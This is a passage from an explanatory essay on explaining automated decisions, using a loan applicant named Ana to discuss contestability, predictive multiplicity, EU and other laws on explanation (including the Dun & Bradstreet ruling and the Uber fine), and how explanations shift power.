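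A general explanation is easy to produce but may be too vague to use, while one that a lender tailors to Ana's situation would require a lot of staff time and personal data. Vredenburgh responds that decision-makers owe people a general account of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use it.

A general account of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government system that checked for welfare overpayments by treating people's annual income as if they had earned it evenly through the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system counted 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so benefits correctly claimed while out of work would look like overpayments. Anyone with seasonal work who learns about the averaging can see what went wrong, without an account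 of how the system handled their own file.

Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable because existing laws already require employers and lenders to give reasons. These laws show that firms can afford to write explanations, but not that the explanations do much good. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests asking whether patients can use an explanation rather than whether they received one. Ana's lender could apply this test by counting how many people with a mistake in their record find it.

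The duty can also vary with the stakes. According to Vredenburgh, an institution should not use opaque procedures to impose serious harms or withhold entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to follow the rules. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough, and the free expert could be an AI system.

### Reasons owed to the public

Informed self-advocacy gives Ana a claim of her own, but other philosophers start from what institutions owe citizens in general. Binns (2018) appeals to public reason, the principle that institutions should justify their rules and decisions in terms all citizens could accept, without relying on claims that some could reasonably reject. Lazar (2024) starts from legitimate authority, arguing that automated systems intensify existing relations of power and that the people who authorise that power must be able to check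 that institutions use it legitimately.

These arguments fit public bodies better than private lenders, and they support justification more than contestability. A ministry might owe the public a defence of its scoring rules even if nobody appealed. But a convincing defence of the formula used to score Ana would not reveal that her debt figure is wrong.

They are also contested. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects the argument from legitimacy for medical AI, and Karlan and Kugelberg deny that public reason supports a right to an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl propose a different basis in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023). They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using automated systems can violate those duties. On this view, the lender might wrong Ana by relying on a figure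 it never checked, even if she never finds out.

### Four ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, ask what an applicant would have to show to get a decision reversed under the decision-maker's own standards. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and sets a threshold, τ, for the risk it will accept.

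Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment for people with data x, and p̂(x) the model's estimate of it. The lender sets an approval threshold τ, so it should approve an applicant if p(x) > τ. It actually approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data in its records, which may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use these terms to define four levels of grounds for reversing a decision, from strongest to weakest.

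| Level | Definition | Example, if the lender requires a chance above 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about y | The lender refuses Ana, who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from the one that p(x) warrants | 85 percent of people with Ana's true data repay, but the lender refuses her |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an unwarranted decision for some data close to the applicant's | The lender wrongly approves someone very similar to Ana |
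| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate p̂ is wrong for some data close to the applicant's | The model estimates 60 percent for someone similar whose true chance is 70 percent |

A decision can be wrong at the top level without being wrong at the next one. If 70 in 100 people with Ana's data would repay, the lender should still refuse all of them under its threshold, although it will be wrong about 70. If the lender's data are accurate, an error at one of the lower three levels implies an error at the level below it. An unwarranted decision about Ana means that the model makes an unwarranted decision in her neighbourhood, and so its estimate there must be wrong. The reverse doesn't follow, and an error in the neighbourhood isn't enough to overturn her refusal, because almost every model makes mistakes somewhere.

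Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods reach only the two lowest levels, even when people combine them with sound common sense. Their counterexamples use an invented model with one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 50 percent. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x | True chance (%) | Model's estimate (%) | Warranted decision | Model's decision |
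|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26 | 52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 55 | 90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60 | 80 | Approve | Approve |

An applicant at 0.20 might receive a counterfactual explanation that the model would have approved them at 0.26. They could rightly object that two such similar people should get the same decision, but in this case both should be refused. The applicant can tell from the counterfactual that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one.

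LIME has a similar limitation. Around 0.60, it would report that a higher x lowers the estimate, although a higher x should raise it. The model's estimates there are wrong, but every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct. An applicant would also have to rule out LIME's own simplification as the cause of the wrong direction, and the paper gives a condition for how closely LIME must fit the model.

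The researchers found a real example in a set of 1,000 German credit records. A decision tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help an applicant, though perhaps the tree should have refused both requests. The researchers had searched for the refused applicant who needed the smallest change to be approved, and had deliberately let the tree grow without limit. The tree was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than a lender who approved everyone, because 70 percent of the records were good risks. The case illustrates the logic well, but it doesn't show how often this happens at a competent lender.

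Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about a third method, Anchors, is weaker. Anchors finds conditions that are together enough to produce the model's decision, such as a low account balance and a long loan. Suppose a correct rule states that anyone with high savings should get a loan, and Anchors shows that the model refuses people with long loans. Freiesleben and colleagues infer only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. But if the refused applicant has high savings and the rule has no exceptions, the refusal itself is wrong. Their counterexample uses a person whom the rule doesn't cover, so this problem doesn't arise. Still, an applicant with high savings could make this argument without Anchors, and would struggle to prove that the rule has no exceptions, since large debts might outweigh high savings.

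All of this concerns what it takes to overturn a decision. Even an absurd explanation can meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review, because a reviewer who hears that asking for 38 more would have secured the loan has good reason to look at the case again.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Proof that Ana's debt figure is outdated belongs to the most convincing kind. If she proves that she has no debts, the formula gives her 40 points, and the lender must either approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own formula.

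Such mistakes are hard to notice. Applicants know what they wrote on the form, but may not know what a credit bureau added, or whether a court record in their file belongs to someone else with the same name. Most counterfactuals won't reveal these errors. "With an income of 44, you would have been approved" is true of Ana's record, but doesn't suggest that her debt figure is wrong. "With debts of 0, you would have been approved" would alert her to the error. But with the typical spreads used earlier, the change to her income is the smallest, so a method that picks a single counterfactual would leave out her debts.

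Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records misstate her debt-to-income ratio. Data errors tend to be random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals is guaranteed to expose them. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm that their records are correct. As a requirement, this could read: "Before refusing an application, the lender shall show the applicant every recorded figure that affects the score, and shall recompute the score within five working days of receiving proof of an error."

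Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. A developer who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse Ana and 40 approve her. If she ought to get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her. If she ought not to, 40 are. Whatever the truth, a model drawn at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general, this minimum is

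θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

This 40 percent minimum chance of error is useful, but it applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides, and not to Ana's refusal in particular. Estimating the chance that her refusal is wrong also requires a view of how likely each answer was to be right. The minimum would still be 40 percent if 60 models approved her and 40 refused, but her complaint would be much stronger, so a lender that reports multiplicity should give the number of models on each side. Even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, because 100 models trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake.

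A split is a good reason for a person to examine the file, but it would be a weak reason to approve Ana automatically.

The 60 models that reject her application also count as evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender should sample the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, which would stop it from collecting only models that match its decision.

The remaining kind of evidence is a fact the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Ana could show that she paid her rent on time for six years before her last move, a record the formula cannot count. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They prove that an ideal model with extra information makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than an ideal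 model without it.

The proof assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone and knows how to weigh it. In practice, applicants choose what to send. Ana might enclose her rent receipts and leave out a warning that she is about to lose her job. The lender also has no model that includes rent receipts, so Ana has to argue that they matter, and the outcome may depend on how well she negotiates. These are reasons to have a person assess new evidence carefully, rather than to refuse to look at it.

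An explanation can help people work out which facts to send when they challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have given a different answer if he were not vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so this pattern doesn't apply to him. He can use this counterfactual to identify which part of the reasoning to challenge. The prediction could still be right, though, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

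None of this evidence helps someone who rejects the lender's standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. If recent movers do repay less often, a refusal based on the address rule can be epistemically correct and still be unfair to women.

### Letting people put their own questions to the model

Nobody can predict which counterfactual an applicant will need. Huang and Grote show that the number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of characteristics considered. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but accept her if both were. An employer that wanted to rule out discrimination would have to check every combination of characteristics. Two characteristics give three combinations, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals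 to disclose can also leave out those that reflect badly on it.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that decision subjects should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. This would take the choice of counterfactuals away from the decision-maker. It would also let people use private knowledge. Behm, for example, could have asked what would have happened with a better personality test, without first telling the employer about his illness.

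The proposal would help with some of Ana's possible complaints more than others.

| Ana's complaint | Would a question to the model help? |
|---|---|
| Her debts are 0, not 4 | Yes, if she enters the correct figure |
| Most equally good models would approve her | No, because she can question only the lender's model |
| The lender ignored her rent payments | No, because the formula has no such input |
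| The address rule disadvantages women | Not by itself, because changing her sex changes nothing |

Even when the mistake is in the debt figure, whether Ana finds it depends on the tool's design. If the tool starts from the lender's hidden record and lets her change one input at a time, she could use up her questions on income and never discover the mistake. If she has to enter all her details afresh, she types 36, 0 and 2, and the first answer is an approval, which contradicts her letter. The lender could let every applicant do this once without counting it towards the limit on questions.

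The limit exists because answers reveal information. If the tool returns scores, Ana can learn the whole formula from three questions, each raising one input by 1. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", she learns much less. Suppose she knows that the income she needs is a whole number from 37 to 52. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so she needs four questions to find that it is 44. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such access, but they define it as access to the model's estimated probabilities. This would tell applicants more but would also expose more of the model. In some systems, people could also use the answers to infer sensitive information. A limit for each person reduces these risks, but applicants could still pool their answers.

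A larger problem is that people may not know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but may not have realised it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law, the field and the model, and could ask the right questions, as a doctor does with a patient. Vredenburgh adds that such experts see many cases and can notice patterns that no single applicant would. If ten people in a month told the same adviser that their repaid debts still appeared on file, the adviser would have good reason to suspect the lender's data supplier.

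Huang and Grote argue for combining questions with case workers, but they don't test the combination or say how much cost is acceptable. A trial could give some volunteers a copy of their record, others a set of questions, and others both with an adviser, then count how many in each group find a planted mistake. A lender should probably start with the copy of the record because it is much cheaper.

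Ana would still need somebody at the lender with the authority to act on what she finds. Seeing a score of 40 on her screen won't get her a loan if nobody has to reopen her file. Vredenburgh observes that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process, which in turn does little for people who don't know whether they should appeal.

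## What the law requires an explanation to do

Several laws require lenders to explain their decisions, and some also require them to reopen a case like Ana's. A designer can draw requirements from each law by asking who owes what to whom, and when. This is hard because legislators often chose words such as "meaningful" and "clear", which nobody can test. Courts and regulators have to decide which explanations comply.

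### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European ruling on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a serious decision about them by automated means alone.

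The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to provide this information. The bureau went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which did not explain her score. The score it sent her also suggested very good credit, so it could hardly be the one that led to the refusal. The bureau disclosed nothing more after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that the bureau had done enough, and CK sued again.

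This time the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the bureau had to disclose to CK. The expert's list included the data the bureau had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The bureau would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all of this.

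On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her data the bureau had used, however complex the system was. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them.

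A company can't meet this standard by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

Ana's letter would probably pass, since it names all three inputs and gives a change for each. A letter that only told her to earn 8 more might fail, because she wouldn't learn that the lender had also used her debts and her address. A lender could turn the ruling into a requirement: "Every explanation shall name each item of personal data that affected the result, and state at least one change that would have led to a different result." This is easy with three inputs, but a complete list of a hundred would no longer be concise, and the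 Court didn't say whether completeness or concision should take priority.

The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal requirement. A convincing account that doesn't match the model would breach the GDPR, however well CK understood it. But the Court did not say how far an approximation may depart from the model, which is what a lender that relies on LIME would most need to know.

The ruling separates the explanation from the data. Another part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data, which they can check for errors. Ana would find her outdated debt figure in that copy, so she should ask for both the copy and the explanation, and a helpful lender would send them together.

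### Who decides what is secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. The Court ruled that a company that calls its formula secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and may order the company to disclose all or part of it. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

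As a general rule, Austrian law had denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a legislature can't decide the outcome of each case in advance. It also stressed that weighing the interests should not leave the person with no information at all.

This procedure for resolving conflicts leaves open who should win them. Suppose Ana's lender wants to keep its weights secret. The authority might let it withhold the formula but order it to state the three changes that would have brought approval. This would protect very little, because the figures 8, 4 and 4 reveal the relative weights. Allowing the lender to state only one change would better protect the secret but tell Ana less. Either way, someone independent would have seen the formula and could compare it with the explanation. This valuable check happens only if the company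 claims secrecy or the authority investigates.

CK's case also shows how long enforcement can take. She had a final court order in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce it. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute, so after its ruling the case had to go back to Vienna. Other companies heard about the ruling quickly. The Austrian data protection authority alerted the trade body for financial service providers in a circular within two weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

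### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right depended on the decision being solely automated. The bureau might have replied that it had only supplied a number and that the phone company had made the decision. The phone company could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court had closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, and had paused CK's case until then. It held that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. As Tietjen and Klein (2023) explain, such a bureau needs a specific law or the person's explicit consent if it has no contract with them. This follows from Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless one of a few exceptions applies. Even under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people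 can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

These rights may not apply if a person really makes the decision. Suppose Ana's loan officer reads every file and sometimes approves applicants with 32 points. The decision is then not solely automated, and the lender may not owe her an explanation under this part of the GDPR. If officers overrule the score in only 2 of every 1,000 cases, the lender's claim that people decide is much less believable. A lender that wants to rely on human involvement should record how often its officers overrule the score.

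### Duties that apply even when a person decides

Newer European laws don't depend on the decision being solely automated. The table sets them beside the GDPR and two laws from outside Europe.

| Law | Who owes what to whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A company that decides by automated means alone owes the person an explanation | On request, normally within a month; since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A lender that uses automated processing owes the consumer an explanation, a hearing and a review | On request; from 20 November 2026 |
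| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer owes the affected person an explanation of the system's role and the decision | On request; in practice from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 13 | A provider owes authorities documentation, and deployers instructions for use | Before the system goes on the market; from 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A platform owes the worker an explanation, written reasons for serious decisions, and a review | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
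| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender owes a refused applicant the main reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request after the refusal |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | A company that decides by automated means alone owes the person its criteria and a review | On request; since 2020 |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of these for Ana. If a lender's assessment of her finances involves automated processing, she has a right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal, though the directive doesn't entitle her to a loan. When the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she can have a person assess her case, and how she can contest the decision. The directive takes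 effect through national laws and doesn't cover mortgages.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, such as one used for credit scoring, hiring or public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide these even if it bought the system and doesn't have the information needed to explain the decision.

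The Act may not cover Ana's lender. It isn't meant for systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it could exclude a formula whose weights the staff chose by hand. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law gives no equivalent right, so borrowers will probably rely more on the Consumer Credit Directive.

On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main obligations for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not cover Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus leaves the dates of other obligations unchanged.

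Article 86 probably can't bind anyone in practice before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of the Act. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already in use on that later date only if the design changes significantly from then on. On the most natural reading, this exempts every listed system in use today. A private lender that introduces a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

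The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, sets more precise duties. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. An engineer could test most of these duties by checking logs and dates, which is much easier than deciding whether an explanation is meaningful.

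### The United States and Brazil

The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just tell Ana that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Nor can it leave out a main reason, even if the connection to repayment is unclear. But the official interpretation allows lenders to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, and gives "length of residence" as an example. A US lender could send Ana that phrase as its main reason. She would learn that her time at her address mattered, but not that four more years there would have brought approval. She would also have no right under this law to have a person review her case.

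Brazil's law is closer to the GDPR. People can ask for a review of solely automated decisions, including credit profiles, and for clear information about the criteria and procedures. The law doesn't require a human to carry out the review, so a company could run the same system again. If a company withholds information as a commercial secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination across everyone it affects. Under the European procedure, a regulator instead examines the secret to decide how much one applicant may see.

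### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

Lawyers and engineers often mean different things by "explanation". A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) calls this a "translation gap". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues, using credit scoring as its example, that an explanation limited to technical details doesn't give applicants knowledge they can act on. It cites research in which tax lawyers found that explanations from technical methods looked nothing like the ones they normally worked with. Companies can add instructions for reading an explanation, but whoever writes them may introduce further bias.

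Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. A legal expert worked out which properties each part of the Act calls for. For Article 86, an explanation should name every input that mattered and no others, stay stable under small changes and be short. It should also be fairly hard to manipulate, which counts half as much as stability. The researchers then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, divided each rating by 5, averaged the results within three categories, and averaged the three category scores to get an overall score.

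Anchors, for example, got 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is (1 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 out of 5, or 0.33. The ratings give these results for six of the methods:

| Method | Fidelity | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (readable rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
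| CEM (minimal changes and sufficient features) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The mapping from articles to properties is useful because it gives lawyers and engineers something specific to debate. The ranking of methods is much less reliable. Anchors comes second despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory. Because the score is an average, Anchors can offset that rating with short explanations, but a company can't usually excuse a breach of one legal duty by doing well on another. If a method needed at least 3 on each of the four mandatory properties, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass. The scale is also generous, since a method with none of the properties would still score 0.20.

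The ratings are expert judgements. The researchers had ChatGPT draft them from the literature and then revised every one. Modest changes to the legal weights left the rankings the same, but the researchers didn't vary the ratings, which are the more doubtful input. If Anchors got 4 for brevity instead of 5, it would fall from second place to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are a guide to promising methods and don't prove compliance.

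The results are also in some tension with the ruling in CK's case, where the Court suggested that counterfactuals could be enough under the GDPR. DiCE gets the lowest rating for stability because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs. If Ana asked twice, she might hear first that she should earn more and then that she should clear her debts. Both answers would be true, so this need not breach the GDPR, but she could reasonably wonder which to follow.

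No method in the study can supply everything Article 86 requires, because none shows what the loan officer did with the score. To explain the system's role, the lender needs a record of its own procedure. The lender could require that "every refusal letter shall state who made the decision, what the system recommended, and whether that person had the authority to depart from it."

### The fine on Uber

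The largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people went to the ride-hailing company Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined it 824,990,000 euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and sometimes permanently for low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn through the app while locked out. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in the decisions. It also found that Uber had not informed drivers sufficiently, according to the official statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

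The conduct Uber was fined for took place between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*. Uber said in August 2026 that it would appeal. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's 1.2 billion euro fine, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

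Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions, so better explanations alone would not have made it compliant. An earlier fine, in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers was only 10 million euros. Designers therefore need to decide who will make the decision before working on how to explain it.

The fine may deter other companies, but it came too late to help most of the drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, had complained on behalf of more than 170 of them in 2020. Drivers who lost income don't receive the fine and would have to claim compensation separately. The two-week deadline in the Platform Work Directive could do more for a driver who needs to work next month.

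### What groups can ask for

Most of these duties require explaining one decision to one person. A woman refused by Ana's lender could get every explanation available to her and still not learn that the address rule puts women 8 points behind men on average. She would need other applicants' scores to see this. The Vienna expert's list might have given CK some other people's scores, but under the Court's ruling such data go to an authority or a court, which decides what CK may see.

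From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of the listed high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias. The Omnibus also allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for discrimination where this is strictly necessary, but explicitly does not require them to. Equality bodies can obtain documents about a system through the national authority that supervises it, but none of these rules gives the affected group a right to an answer.

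Workers have somewhat stronger collective rights than borrowers. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform workers' representatives about their automated systems and lets the representatives bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for. The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers no equivalent rights. An association can complain for many people at once, as the French one did for the drivers, and US applicants can sue a lender together. But the people affected first have to suspect that their cases have something in common, and a lender can give each applicant every explanation the law requires without telling them that.

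## Power and whether explanations shift it

Ana could receive every explanation the law requires and still be unable to do anything about the lender's refusal. Whether explanations help people in her position depends on what gives the lender power over them.

Power is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others oppose it. The lender exercises it by refusing Ana the loan she wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that deciding an open dispute like this one is only the most visible form of power. People also have power if they can control what others may question, or shape what others know and want.

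Suppose the lender's complaint form has boxes for a wrong income, a wrong debt and a wrong address history. Ana can use it to correct a figure, but not to object that the lender shouldn't count addresses at all, so nobody has to answer that objection. Tucker (2026), in *Question Zero for Explainability and Vice Versa*, argues that organisations should begin by asking whether to adopt an AI system, which Tucker calls Question Zero. Even a good explanation of Ana's 32 points comes too late to inform that decision.

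Power over what people know and want is the hardest to see. If Ana has heard for years that moving house is a sign of irresponsibility, she may read "two years at current address", blame herself and never dispute the refusal. Critics of Lukes ask how an outsider could tell that she has been misled, since people sometimes accept a refusal because the reasons are good. One practical check is whether she would still accept it after learning something the lender left out, such as evidence that people who move for work repay as reliably as everyone else.

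### Fair decisions and unchecked power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, meaning that nothing forces the holder to consider their interests. A standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave depends on the master's goodwill to be spared one.

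Two lenders could make exactly the same decisions and still differ in how much unchecked power they have over customers. Both use Ana's formula, have equal error rates for women and men, and made no mistakes last year. The first has a conscientious owner who is free to change the weights or overrule a score at any time without telling anyone, but has never abused this power. The second has to record a reason for every change, and an ombudsman can reverse its decisions. An auditor who examined only last year's decisions would find the two equally fair, but the first lender's customers would have no protection if the owner took a dislike to them.

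Power can do harm even if nobody abuses it, because it can affect how people behave. A borrower who knows that the owner could turn her down next time on a whim has a good reason not to complain this time.

### The argument that explanations shift power

Hopes that explanations will help usually rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Decision-makers have power over decision subjects partly because they know the rule and decision subjects don't.
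2. Explanations pass on that knowledge.
3. People can use the knowledge to protect their interests.

If all three are true, explanations shift some power from decision-makers to decision subjects.

The argument fits some cases well. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The agency alleged that the company's software rejected every woman of 55 or over and every man of 60 or over. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, according to Rana (2026) in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, a paper for the digital rights group Masaar. It is hard to imagine a company writing to all of them to say it had rejected them because of their age. If the allegation was true, the rule could last only as long as applicants didn't know about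 it.

### When people have nowhere else to go

Much of a decision-maker's power does not depend on secrecy. Suppose the lender would charge Ana 600 euros in interest. If another lender would charge her 700, a refusal costs her 100 euros and causes some inconvenience. If the only alternative charges 2,000, a refusal costs her 1,400. The lender has far more power over her in the second case, although its formula is equally secret in both.

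When there are many lenders, an explanation can be useful to Ana even if she can't challenge the decision. Once she knows that her address lowered her score by 8 points, she can look for a lender that doesn't count addresses. But suppose she also works at the only warehouse in town, where the scheduling software gives fewer shifts to people who turn down Sunday work. The company explains this rule to her accurately and in full. She may be glad to know it, but all she can do in response is work more Sundays, which is what the company wanted.

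Even a choice of lenders may not help an applicant if they all buy the same score. If three lenders each refuse 30 percent of applicants for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If they all use one credit bureau's score with the same threshold, the chance is 30 percent. Ana then gains nothing by taking her explanation to the next lender, and the bureau has more power over her than any of the lenders does.

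In the *Nature* essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*, Kalluri (2020) argues that AI researchers work mostly on giving decision-makers accurate information and do little for the people the data describe. Those people need ways to investigate a system, and also to contest, influence or get rid of it. By this standard, the warehouse's explanation achieves very little, because the staff still have no say in the rule.

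In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithmic systems accountable. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposing a bad practice changes little if the people responsible have nothing to fear from exposure, and it may only make everyone else more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do.

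These are conceptual arguments, and they don't show that knowledge makes no difference. The word "partly" in the first premise implies that power has other sources, so explanations can shift only the part that depends on people's ignorance. That part is likely to be large when people could go elsewhere, or when the decision-maker couldn't defend the rule in public, but it is small at the warehouse.

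### Explanations written by the other side

Unlike a leaked rulebook, an explanation is prepared for its readers by the party whose power it is supposed to reduce. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) examines what happens when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer who explains a model to find its faults has good reason to want an accurate explanation. A lender that explains a refusal may want an accurate model but explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest.

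Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to be trusted in this situation. The model represents the world coarsely and incompletely, which limits what any explanation can express. Even within that representation, no decision has a uniquely correct explanation. The provider can therefore choose among many explanations and, without tampering with a particular explanation method, find ones that nobody can contest.

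Ana's lender could compare her with any of three groups of applicants and mention any one of three changes, which makes nine accurate letters. Suppose its customer service team tries all nine for a month and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. Nobody on the team has lied. The chosen letter may be the clearest, or it may just as well be the one that best hides what people would object to, and the number of complaints doesn't show which. Providers can also mislead people deliberately, and Popoola and Sheppard cite several studies showing that explanations can conceal discrimination.

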